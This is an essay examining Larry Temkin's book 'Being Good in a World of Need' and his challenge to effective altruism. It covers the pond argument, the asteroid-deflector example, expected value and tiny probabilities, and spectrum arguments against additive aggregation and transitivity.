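# Larry Temkin's "Being Good in a World of Need" and its challenge to expected-value reasoning in effective altruism

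## The book and its claim that goodness is more than doing the most good

*Being Good in a World of Need* is a 2022 book by Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher at Rutgers University, about what well-off people ought to do for people in need. Temkin has no doubt that they ought to do something, but he is much less sure that donations to international aid organisations do the good that donors expect. He also denies that being a good person is only a matter of doing the most good. This view conflicts with much of the thinking in effective altruism, the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it.

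### How the book came about

Temkin knew the movement firsthand. In an article that shares the book's title, Temkin (2019) recalls helping to launch two university chapters of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income. He launched the Manchester chapter with the philosopher Peter Singer and the Princeton chapter with the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He was also the first doctoral student of Derek Parfit, who supported effective altruism, and had written two long books, *Inequality* (1993) and *Rethinking the Good* (2012), on what makes one outcome better than another.

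His doubts about aid go back to a dinner with Parfit, the economist Angus Deaton, a billionaire and several other philosophers. In a July 2022 interview with Ben Yeoh on Then Do Better, Temkin described how the evening gave him bad dreams and led him to look for differences between saving a drowning child and giving to a charity. He presented the results in three Uehiro Lectures in Oxford in November 2017. According to the abstracts in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2017 Lectures*, the first lecture compared effective altruism with his own view, the second listed the differences he had found, and the third covered the unintended effects of aid. He turned the third lecture into the 2019 article. The book was published on 27 January 2022, according to the centre's announcement of *Being Good in a World of Need*. Several effective altruists had already replied to the article, so their replies address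 a short, early statement of part of his case.

*Being Good in a World of Need* is mostly about aid. Barnes & Noble's page for the book lists sixteen chapters. The first two introduce the subject and Temkin's earlier views, and the third discusses Singer and effective altruism. Chapters 4 to 10 cover direct and indirect aid, corruption inside and outside aid organisations, the effects of aid on local labour markets, the difficulty of predicting from a model project whether later ones will succeed, and paternalism. Chapters 11 to 13 concern what Temkin calls Deaton's worry, that aid may do more harm than good by making governments less responsive to their citizens. Chapter 14 returns to responsibility and fairness, and the last two take stock. No chapter title mentions the far future or expected value, although the book includes a much-discussed example about paying for an asteroid deflector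 instead of relieving poverty.

### The ideas in dispute

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. A person can take part in effective altruism without being a consequentialist, because they can want to know where a donation does the most good and still think that other things matter morally.

Donors rarely know exactly what their money will do, so they need a way to value uncertain results. The usual method is to calculate expected value, which Temkin calls "expected utility", by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose option A saves ten people for certain, while option B has a one in a hundred chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody.

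- Option A: 1 × 10 = 10 lives
- Option B: 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives

By expected value B is twice as good, even though 99 times in 100 it achieves nothing.

Two further ideas concern the values in such a sum. Additive aggregation means measuring the value of an outcome by adding up the benefits and harms to everyone in it. Transitivity means that if A is better than B, it is also better than anything that B is better than. Temkin argues against them mainly in his 2012 book, *Rethinking the Good*. According to the National Humanities Center's summary, he presents many examples in which attractive value judgments conflict with transitivity, and he stays neutral on which side to give up.

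Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our most important choices is their effect on the long-run future. Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, observes that much longtermist reasoning places all possible futures on one transitive scale of welfare and then maximises expected value. Anyone who doubts either step therefore has a reason to doubt that reasoning, whatever they think of aid.

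### Singer's pond

The argument that Temkin starts from is much older than effective altruism. Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, which Giving What We Can reprints, in November 1971, while refugees in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to the essay breaks the argument into four premises, along these lines:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
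2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities.
3. Much of what they would otherwise buy has no moral significance.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything morally significant, ought to do so.
5. Therefore people in rich countries ought to give, and they act wrongly if they spend the money on such purchases instead.

Singer's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the pond example supports. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in will muddy the passer-by's clothes, which hardly matters beside a child's death, so the passer-by ought to wade in. Singer adds that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference. His stronger version of the premise replaces moral significance with "comparable moral importance". On that version, people might have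 to give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped the refugees.

Temkin pointed out in the first Uehiro lecture that the pond example fits both effective altruism and his own view. Anyone who saves the child produces the better outcome and also does what a decent person would do. To find out which of the two makes the rescue right, one needs a case in which producing the better outcome differs from doing what a decent person would do.

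### Sudden Epiphany

Temkin gives such a case, Sudden Epiphany, in chapter 3. Marcos Picchio (2023) recounts it in his review of the book for *Economics and Philosophy*. A reasonably well-off man comes upon a drowning child. He is wearing an expensive watch that is not waterproof and that he cannot take off. As he is deciding what to do, he realises that if he keeps the watch dry, he can sell it and give the money to an effective aid organisation, which will save more than one life, so he lets the child drown.

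Because the watch will not come off, the man cannot both rescue the child and sell the watch. Because he really will donate the proceeds, nobody can accuse him of caring more about his property than about a life. Temkin still expects readers to think that the man acts wrongly if he lets the child drown. Others had noticed the problem before the book. In *The callousness objection* (2019), Andreas Mogensen discusses whether one might have to let the child in the pond drown in order to save more people through donations, a conclusion that seems to follow from reasoning very like Singer's. Mogensen tries to reconcile the intuition that the duty to donate is as strong as the duty to save the child with the intuition that one should still not leave the child in the water.

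Temkin instead thinks that Singer's followers have conflated the impulse to rescue with the general duty of beneficence, the duty to do good for others. He agrees with Singer that beneficence does not weaken with distance. But he thinks that a person who directly encounters someone in need of rescue acquires a special obligation, which can take precedence over the general duty. He traces this obligation to virtue, and writes that without the traits that move people to costly rescues, human life would be "sadder, bleaker, colder, less valuable, and less praiseworthy". The 2019 article gives the real example of rescuers who search the rubble for days after an earthquake on the off chance of finding one more survivor. Cost-effectiveness would almost never justify the expense, but most people admire the rescuers for searching.

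### Temkin's pluralism

Behind the case stands a general position, pluralism, which Temkin sets out in the second half of chapter 2. He holds that there are separate moral reasons of three kinds:

- Outcome-based reasons come from the good or harm that an act brings about. These are the reasons that effective altruists measure.
- Virtue-based reasons come from what a person of good character would do and feel.
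- Deontological reasons come from duties, such as the duty to keep a promise. In the 2019 article Temkin mentions the common view that one ought not to break a promise even to stop five other people from breaking theirs.

He is also a pluralist about what makes outcomes good. Global health experts often measure success in disability-adjusted life years, a unit the World Health Organization uses to count what people lose to ill-health. Temkin objects in the article that equality, fairness and justice also count. When Yeoh asked him about the British health service, which will generally pay up to about £30,000 for a year of good-quality life but spends far more on premature babies, Temkin declined to put a price on a life. He asked what would be fair, and why a society should choose between two patients when it could choose between a patient and a private jet.

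Temkin gives no formula for weighing the three kinds of reason against one another. He admits in the abstract of the first lecture that his discussion does not get much further than Singer's towards settling what people should do, all things considered. But in the 2019 article he writes that in some cases we should help people in dire straits "even if doing so may ultimately do more harm than good", a claim that hardly any consequentialist could accept.

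### How much the case proves

If the man in Sudden Epiphany acts wrongly even though his choice saves more lives, then the number of lives saved does not settle what is right. But the case alone does not favor virtue over other explanations of why he acts wrongly. One could equally say that the child, by being there and in danger, has a claim on the man, which would make the reason deontological.

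The case also does not refute Singer's principle as Singer wrote it. The man must give up something morally significant, either the child's life or the lives that the watch would have paid for. The fourth premise covers only people who can help without such a loss, so it does not apply to him. The stronger version of the principle is harder to reconcile with the case, because if the watch would save a hundred people, one death may not be of comparable importance. But Singer counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that can excuse a person from helping, and those who think it wrong in itself to abandon the child can appeal to that exception. Temkin concedes, as Picchio notes, that "morally significant" need not mean significant by consequentialist standards. His objection is really to those who judge moral significance by consequences alone.

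Few effective altruists describe themselves that way. MacAskill and Pummer's encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism* defines the project as trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints", meaning without doing things that are forbidden however much good they would do. In *What is social impact?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises people to aim for impact while also building good character and respecting rights. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Andreas Mogensen on whether effective altruism is just for consequentialists*, suggest that the project probably needs only one premise, a simple principle of beneficence.

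This reply is good but incomplete. The usual side-constraints forbid harming people, and the man in Sudden Epiphany fails to help but harms nobody. Effective altruists who want to condemn him must either add a constraint that covers failing to rescue or give good character weight of its own, as 80,000 Hours seems to do. Either way, they accept much of what Temkin wants.

A consequentialist can also defend the disposition to rescue instead of the single act. Clark and Pummer make a similar point about a different drowning case in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, a reply to the 2019 article. Since deliberation has drawbacks and a quick rescue is unlikely to do harm, they write, "the best strategy is to dive in unthinkingly". The same reasoning applies here, because people who stop at the water's edge to compare charities will sometimes miscalculate, and some will end up neither rescuing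 nor donating. Temkin's remark about a sadder and colder world supports this defence, since it is partly a claim about how good life would be if people lacked the disposition to rescue. This defence does not change the verdict on the man himself. The case stipulates that his calculation is correct, so a consequentialist who judges acts one at a time has to say that he did the right thing, perhaps adding that we should not want people to be like him. Readers who find that answer intolerable have a reason to side with Temkin, though a weaker one if they distrust their reactions to such artificial cases.

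Even if Temkin is right about the pond, his argument has limited bearing on where to send money. A donor choosing between two charities is not face to face with anyone, so the special duty of rescue does not help decide between them. For that choice, Temkin has to rely on his other reasons. The most important, which Picchio points to, is that aid can harm innocent people and enrich the guilty. This gives donors a deontological reason for caution even where the total effect is good, though Temkin does not treat it as an absolute bar to "dealing with the devil".

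How far Temkin disagrees with effective altruists also depends on which ones. William MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) describes effective altruism as a project that makes no claims about what anyone ought to do, and reports that 70 per cent of the movement's leaders favoured such a definition in a 2015 survey. Pluralism is compatible with that definition. MacAskill also quotes an earlier formulation by Singer, on which a fully ethical life "involves doing the most good we can". Temkin flatly denies this. In a message of July 2018 that Clark and Pummer print, he called pursuing the project "likely to be both permissible and laudable" but doubted that a truly good person would always, or even generally, act from it.

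### What reviewers made of the pluralism

Picchio judges it "without a doubt the most important contribution" of the book, partly because consequentialists have dominated the philosophical discussion of aid and mainstream economists mostly evaluate policies by their effects on welfare, so neither group has had much reason to ask about virtue or duty. He is more critical of Temkin's use of the empirical literature, and he does not think the book amounts to a devastating critique of effective altruism.

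David O'Brien (2025), reviewing *Being Good in a World of Need* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, calls Temkin's case "patient, careful, and rigorous". He takes its central point to be that the affluent clearly have obligations to people in need, but that it is far from clear what those obligations are. He notes that Temkin contrasts himself here with many effective altruists, who think the content of the obligations is relatively clear. The contrast fits some effective altruists better than others. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members of the movement, cited by MacAskill, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. The respondents were self-selected, but their answers suggest that members disagree about what people owe.

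The economist Tyler Cowen reads Temkin as closer to the movement than either of them does. In *Larry Temkin takes half a red pill* (2022), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he describes Temkin as "mostly pro-EA" and complains mainly that the book has too little about innovation and economic growth. Cowen thinks Temkin's pluralism makes its biggest difference in a bet that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor, had seemed willing to take: double or nothing with the world's population at odds of 51 to 49. He does not think Temkin would take it. If twice the population is worth twice as much, one round has an expected value of 1.02 worlds, slightly better than the current one, but the chance that anyone survives ten rounds is about 1 in 840.

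## Whether expected value should decide between present need and the far future

Cowen's double-or-nothing bet puts everyone alive at risk. In Temkin's less dramatic example from *Being Good in a World of Need*, a donor must choose between helping very poor people now and slightly reducing the chance that an asteroid ends human history. Temkin made up the numbers in this example, and he says his argument doesn't depend on whether they are realistic.

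### Poverty Elimination and Asteroid Deflector

Poverty Elimination is certain to help 100 million people. Without it, each will live 15 years at a level of −50, far below the point at which life is worth living. With it, each will live 75 years at a level of 100. The gain is 750 + 7,500 = 8,250 units per person, or 825 billion in all.

The same money would pay for Asteroid Deflector. Temkin supposes that each year there is a 1 in 50 million chance of an asteroid wiping out all life on Earth, or 1 in 250,000 over 200 years. The deflector has a one in a thousand chance of working, so it raises humanity's chance of surviving those 200 years by four in a billion. If humanity survives, there is a 90 per cent chance of a splendid future, with 100 billion people alive at any time, at a level of 200, for 500 million years. The expected value of that future is 9,000 billion billion units. Temkin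 then imagines that more money becomes available twice, and each time the donor could spend it on a backup machine instead of on the poor.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty Elimination | 100 million people × 8,250 | 825 |
| Asteroid Deflector | 4 in a billion × 9,000 billion billion | 36,000 |
| Backup Machine One | 5% chance of being needed × 36,000 billion | 1,800 |
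| Backup Machine Two | 50% chance of being needed × 1,800 billion | 900 |

Helping the poor has the lower expected value in every comparison, in the first by a factor of more than 43. The arithmetic is correct, but the passage as reprinted online contains two errors. It gives the asteroid risk as 0.000004 per cent where Temkin means 0.0004 per cent, and the deflector's value as 3.6 million million where he means 36 million million.

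The result for the second backup is sensitive to an assumption that Temkin admits is somewhat controversial, that cutting the asteroid risk cuts the total risk of extinction by the same amount. This holds only if nothing else kills humanity first. If other dangers have more than about an 8 per cent chance of doing so within the 200 years, the expected value of Backup Machine Two falls below 825 billion. The deflector itself would still have a higher expected value than Poverty Elimination if that chance were 97 per cent. Expected-value reasoning also doesn't support adding backups indefinitely. A third backup, with a 50 per cent chance of being needed, would be worth 450 billion, less than Poverty Elimination.

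Temkin would fund Poverty Elimination every time. He thinks that choosing the deflector takes us "off the rails", and that each backup takes us further off. But he accepts that we have good reason to devote significant resources to reducing existential risks, such as human extinction, and that expected value has an important role in deciding how to spend money. He calls it "a tool, nothing more", which may partly guide the choice but should not drive it, because we cannot learn from the calculation how much weight its result deserves when we decide what we ought to do.

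### Which feature carries the intuition

Many readers will share Temkin's preference, but the two options differ in several ways. The poor exist now and are desperately badly off. The future people may never exist, and would be very well off if they did. The benefit to the poor is also certain, while the benefit to future people is extremely unlikely. Changing these features one at a time gives some idea of which ones matter.

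Suppose astronomers know that an asteroid will end human life in 150 years, after everyone alive today has died, and that the deflector would certainly stop it. Leaving 100 million people to short, miserable lives would still be terrible, but many who rejected the original deflector would probably pay for this one. Temkin would presumably find this choice much harder, since he has argued that it is very important for high-quality life to continue as far into the future as possible.

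Whether the beneficiaries all stand to lose the same thing seems to matter less. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) describes a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). Everyone in this case stands to lose the same thing, and the gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, yet it still seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

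The case also gives a rough measure of how much extra weight a donor must give the worst-off to reject each option. A donor who gave benefits to the poor three times their normal weight would reject both backup machines but still build the deflector. To reject the deflector as well, the donor would have to give those benefits more than 43 times their normal weight. An ordinary concern for the worst-off therefore explains rejecting the backups better than it explains rejecting the deflector.

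The preference for Poverty Elimination hardly depends on its success being certain. Most people who favoured it would surely still do so if it had only a 50 per cent chance of success. If its chance were also four in a billion, its expected value would be 3,300 units, less than half the benefit the programme would bring to a single person, and few would prefer it to the deflector.

The gap in probability therefore seems to be the main reason for rejecting the deflector, though not for everyone. People who see no value in creating happy lives will reject it at almost any odds, unless it also protects people who already exist. Temkin cannot reject it on that ground, because he sees value in a long future.

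### The replies that Temkin reports

One reply in the book comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote his doctoral dissertation under Temkin. Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) argues that what matters most, in expectation, is how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He told Temkin in correspondence that an asteroid deflector may be among the least effective ways to reduce existential risk. He said effective altruists expect returns thousands or millions of times better from work on nuclear weapons policy, artificial intelligence and threats to liberal democracy. If the whole improvement came from better odds of success, the same money would buy a chance of between four in a million and four in a thousand. At the upper end, the probability is no longer tiny, and much of the intuition against the deflector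 disappears.

The other reply is a view of MacAskill's that Temkin first mentions in section 1.7. MacAskill believes that thoughtful work on global catastrophic risks is more cost-effective than the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, even if we count only deaths in the next 100 years. If he is right, even donors who don't care about the far future should fund this work.

Temkin says that this would be important if true, but that it does not affect his point. People who choose by expected value would fund all the better projects first, and then they would still choose the deflector over helping the poor. He is right in principle. But the world is far from running out of better projects, so the two replies, if their estimates are sound, narrow the disagreement about what to fund now.

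MacAskill had already offered some numbers. In a footnote to his reply to Temkin's 2019 article, MacAskill, in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, assumes that $10 billion of well-targeted philanthropy would reduce the risk of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points. He works out what a gift of $10,000 would then achieve:

- The gift is a millionth of $10 billion, so it has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction.
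- With about 7 billion people alive, it saves 7 present lives in expectation.
- It also saves the future people who would otherwise never be born. MacAskill puts these at five million, assuming that the population stays constant until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in 600 million years.

The first two results follow from his assumptions, but the third, five million lives, looks about ten times too low and so understates his case. If seven billion people are alive at any time and each lives 70 years, there will be 60 million billion lives over 600 million years, and a billionth of that is 60 million.

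For the dispute with Temkin, the 7 present lives matter more. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at around $4,000, so $10,000 spent on nets saves 2.5 people. MacAskill's calculation therefore agrees with the view Temkin attributes to him. But the margin is less than threefold, the $10 billion price in the footnote is an assumption, and many of the people counted as saved would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. The donor's chance of making the difference is also a quarter of the chance in Asteroid Deflector. For individual donors, at least, Temkin did not exaggerate how small the probabilities are.

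### Asteroids in the case for strong longtermism

Temkin grants that his opponents do not recommend projects like Asteroid Deflector, but Greaves and MacAskill come close. They cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next 100 years. They assume that such a collision would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would lower that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion. On these figures, the search would have about a 3 in a trillion chance of saving humanity, which is less than a thousandth of the chance Temkin imagined. Spending the same money on bednets would save about 300,000 people.

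Whether the search is still worth paying for depends on how many people the future would contain. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of that number and calculate how many lives $100 would save or add under each.

| Use of $100 | A trillion trillion future lives | A billion billion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
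| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The smallest estimate assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts about a million years. On that estimate, spending on bednets does far more expected good than the asteroid search and slightly more than pandemic work. Only work on AI still does better than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. The splendid future Temkin imagines would contain roughly 250 million billion lives, fewer than their middle estimate, so he did not inflate the stakes.

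Greaves and MacAskill regard tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. The objection is fanaticism, which in decision theory means preferring a tiny enough chance of a huge enough good to any certain modest good. They answer that the chances are not so tiny for a whole society. By their estimates for AI, spending $1 billion would give a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, where the risk of dying is about one in a million.

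They are less sure about individuals. They calculate that a philanthropist who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. That follows if $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000, but their text says $10 billion at this point, which would make the reduction one in a hundred billion. They are inclined to trust the judgment about society and to distrust intuitions about very small probabilities, which psychologists have found unreliable. This view has some merit, because a hundred thousand gifts of $10,000 make up the $1 billion programme, and it would be odd if the programme were sensible but every gift to it were fanatical.

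### The devil's tickets

A more general argument challenges anyone who rejects long shots. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a less than one in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

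There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. For any certain payoff, and any probability however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability would be better.
- **Timidity** denies that every exchange is an improvement. At some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity** accepts that each ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

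If every exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so no other response is possible. Maximising expected value is reckless unless there is an upper limit on how valuable outcomes can be. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness has an ugly consequence, since reckless people will probably have to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They imagine that our descendants could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into an infinite payoff that is almost certainly impossible.

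They argue that timidity is no better. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A second raffle offers the same chance of winning, but a win saves 10,000 people, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. The second raffle is clearly better. After a thousand changes of this kind, each multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one life off the lesser prize, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may still rank this final raffle no higher than the original.

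The most natural form of timidity, an upper limit on value, would also be a problem for Temkin. If enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe might already be near the limit. Rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then have only trivial value.

Temkin does not state in the asteroid passage which response he accepts. Refusing the deflector does not strictly commit him to rejecting recklessness, because he could say that this particular future is not good enough to justify the gamble. But he objects that the mathematics does not determine what we ought to do, not that the future is too small, so he seems unlikely to accept the last ticket. About 19,300 exchanges like the devil's lead from certainty to a chance of four in a billion, and he has to object to one of them or give up transitivity. Giving up transitivity fits with his book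 *Rethinking the Good*, which Beckstead and Thomas cite for this response, although Temkin does not commit himself to it there. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they call greater confidence in doing so "a fair reaction to the arguments".

The three responses concern which prospects are better, so Temkin, as a pluralist, could grant that the deflector is the better prospect and still insist that we ought to help the poor. This does not help the dying person, who has no duties to weigh and must still decide when to stop. It also leaves unclear how expected value can partly guide a choice without deciding it. If expected value is one reason among several, and its weight grows in proportion to its size without limit, a large enough future will outweigh all the other reasons combined. Beckstead and Thomas prove something similar about people who are unsure which moral theory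 is true. Someone who handles that uncertainty by expected utility and gives any credence to a reckless theory must be reckless too. Temkin therefore needs some limit on how much expected value can count, and he does not supply one.

Other critics of expected value do not necessarily conclude that the poor should come first. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew grants longtermists their consequentialism and their view of what is valuable, but denies that they must maximise expected utility. He recommends a rule that gives more weight to worse outcomes. His argument supports Temkin's claim that expected-value calculations do not settle the choice between present need and the far future. But a very long future could go very badly, so Pettigrew's rule may, as the title suggests, count against preserving it.

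### Duties to people in need

Greaves and MacAskill also try to reach people who reject consequentialism. Their argument has two premises:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important choices that people face today, such as where to give and which career to follow, meet these conditions.
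3. Therefore one ought to choose an option close to the best, which in these cases means one that is close to the best for the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill note that the first premise is very similar to Singer's principle, and Temkin can resist it in much the same way. The premise allows exceptions for prohibitions and for the donor's own interests, but not for a desperate person's claim to be helped. Greaves and MacAskill support it with the examples of voting and fighting in the Second World War, where people are sometimes required to act even though one person's effect on any other is tiny. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that this may be a relevant difference. Temkin's case does involve passing up such a chance, so the premise lacks support where he most needs to deny it. He can also question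 the second premise, because the stakes of a four in a billion chance are high only if expected value is the right way to measure them.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, asks what it would take to reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, without looking closely at the facts. Critics who do this must deny that a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less of improving the long-term future could ever be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive. Wilkinson argues that this denial has implications that are hard to accept. In one comparison, either present people have great lives and a much larger number of later people have merely okay ones, or the reverse. Because any lasting change affects who is born, the later people are different individuals in the two outcomes. Critics may say that the outcome with the great future is no better, since it is worse for present people and its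 later people would not otherwise have existed. Yet if the later population is large enough, that outcome has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality.

Wilkinson does not list Temkin among the critics, and the argument does little to weaken Temkin's position. It concerns which prospects are better, not what anyone ought to do, and Temkin never claims that longtermism would be false regardless of the facts. A 1 in 1,000 chance is also 250,000 times as large as the chance the deflector offers. Temkin can accept the larger chance and refuse the smaller, as long as he has an answer to the devil's offers in between.

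## Whether benefits can be added up and outcomes ranked in one order

The asteroid calculation adds up benefits to different people and places the totals on a single scale. Temkin doubts that either step is always legitimate. He defends these doubts fully in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) and more briefly in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014). His 2019 article on aid applies one of the principles.

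### Spreading burdens thinly

The Disperse Additional Burdens View holds that it is generally better for a larger total burden to be spread over a vast number of people, so that each bears only a little more, than for a smaller total to fall heavily on a few. Temkin's 2019 article illustrates this with an aid group that can either give a village farming equipment, which will relieve the hunger of 1,000 people for fifty years, or give grain to 4 million people, which will relieve their hunger for one week. The equipment prevents 1,000 × 50 × 52 = 2.6 million weeks of hunger and the grain prevents 4 million. Many people still think the equipment does more good, because fifty years without hunger transforms a life in a way that one week does not.

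Someone who adds up harms could agree with them. Fifty years of hunger may ruin a person's health and prospects, so that much hunger may be far more than 2,600 times as bad as one week of it. If it is more than 4,000 times as bad, the equipment also prevents the larger total harm.

This reply does not work for another of Temkin's cases, Lollipops for Life. In outcome A, countless people live long and enormously satisfying lives, but one innocent person suffers unbearable agony for eighty years and then dies a slow, lonely death. In outcome B, that person also has a full, rich life, and everyone else gets one less lick of a lollipop. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, must accept that A is better if there are enough people. If a lick is worth a thousandth of a unit of well-being and the victim loses a million units, A is better once more than a billion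 people get the extra lick. If the agony were worse, A would still be better with a large enough number of people.

Most people reject that verdict, but refusing to add up small benefits has awkward results too. In *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical review of the 2012 book, Voorhoeve (2013) imagines 100 people whose lives are at level 1 on a scale where 0 is as bad as dying young and 100 is a long life in good health. We can raise one of them to 100 or all of them to 2. Temkin's anti-additive principle implies that we should help the one person. Voorhoeve would help all hundred, as would utilitarians and those who give priority to the worst-off.

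### A spectrum argument

Most people do add up benefits and harms in some cases. They think a slightly milder illness is worse overall if it affects far more people. Temkin argues that this additive judgment, combined with the anti-additive one, leads to a contradiction unless we give up transitivity. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first argument of this kind in 1993, prompted by an article Temkin published in 1987.

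Richard Kraut's review of *Rethinking the Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains one of the book's examples, which is about depression. In one outcome, ten people have level 8 depression and are very seriously depressed six days a week. In another, fifty people have level 7 depression, which is slightly less severe and affects them five days a week. The table continues the series, with five times as many people at each step. It also gives illustrative units for how bad the depression is for each person, which halve at each step from 128 to 1.

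| Level of depression | People | Total badness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (very severe, six days a week) | 10 | 1,280 |
| 7 | 50 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 250 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 31,250 | 125,000 |
| 2 | 156,250 | 312,500 |
| 1 (pretty down once a month) | 781,250 | 781,250 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Ten people at level 8 is a better outcome than fifty at level 7, because the depression is only slightly milder and affects five times as many people.
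2. For the same reason, each later outcome is worse than the one before it.
3. If "better than" is transitive, ten people at level 8 is therefore better than 781,250 people at level 1.
4. But ten people in torment nearly every day is worse than any number of people who feel down once a month.

Readers who think a fivefold increase is too small can choose a larger one, or use more steps, each smaller. The argument needs only some increase that would make each neighbouring outcome worse.

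Temkin supports these judgments with shows of hands. He asks audiences whether a pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long, and whether two years of torture is better than one extra mosquito bite a month for a very long life. He estimates that more than 95 per cent say yes to the first question and no to the second. If so, at least 90 per cent give both answers, which conflict if "better than" is transitive. But an audience that hears the questions from a philosopher is not a proper sample. Voorhoeve knows of only one relevant study of cases with many people, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), and only a minority of its respondents accepted both kinds of judgment.

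The spectrum argument may look like the ancient puzzle in which removing one hair at a time seems to prove that a bald man is not bald. Kraut thinks Temkin answers this objection completely. We can escape the puzzle by saying that one hair sometimes makes a difference. To escape the spectrum argument in a similar way, we would have to deny that a slightly milder illness is ever worse overall than a more severe one because it affects vastly more people, and the puzzle about hair gives no reason to deny that.

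Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive, but in the 2014 article he calls that claim "too strong". He now thinks he has shown only that transitivity and the two kinds of judgment cannot all be true. He compares himself to a juggler who has too many fragile balls and must drop one, but cannot decide which.

### Why a cycle defeats maximisation

In the 2012 book, Temkin gives an everyday example of a cycle. He was choosing between a double-sided fireplace for $1,100 (A), a single-sided one for $800 (B) and no fireplace (C). A seemed better than B, since heating a second room was worth another $300. B seemed better than C. But C seemed better than A, because $1,100 was too much for something he would rarely use.

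Suppose we give each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. A's number must be higher than B's, and B's higher than C's, so A's is higher than C's. But C's must also be higher than A's, which is impossible. Without such numbers, we have nothing to multiply by probabilities, so we can't calculate expected value. We also can't pick the best option, because each is worse than one of the others.

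Comparing the options two at a time does not help, because Temkin ends up with whichever one he leaves until last. If he compares A with B, keeps A and then compares it with C, he ends up with no fireplace. If he starts with B and C, keeps B and then compares it with A, he ends up with the double-sided fireplace.

Kraut doubts that the fireplaces form a cycle. Temkin did not know how often he would use them or what else he would do with the money, which could explain why he kept switching between them. Kraut also finds even genuine cycles less alarming than Temkin does. Someone whose best standard produces a cycle can use a second-best standard that does not. This makes a choice possible, but the person must still give up an option that their best standard ranks higher.

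### The essentially comparative view

Temkin's explanation of the cycles begins with two views of what makes an outcome good. On the internal aspects view, an outcome's value depends only on its own features, so it stays the same whatever we compare it with. On the essentially comparative view, the factors that matter can depend on the alternatives. For example, the number of people matters a great deal when we compare level 8 with level 7, but hardly matters when we compare level 8 with level 1, because the difference in severity is so large.

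The philosopher Oscar Horta objected that the additive and anti-additive judgments contradict each other. Temkin (2014) answered in *Reply to Horta* that they apply to different pairs of outcomes, so they conflict only if we also assume transitivity.

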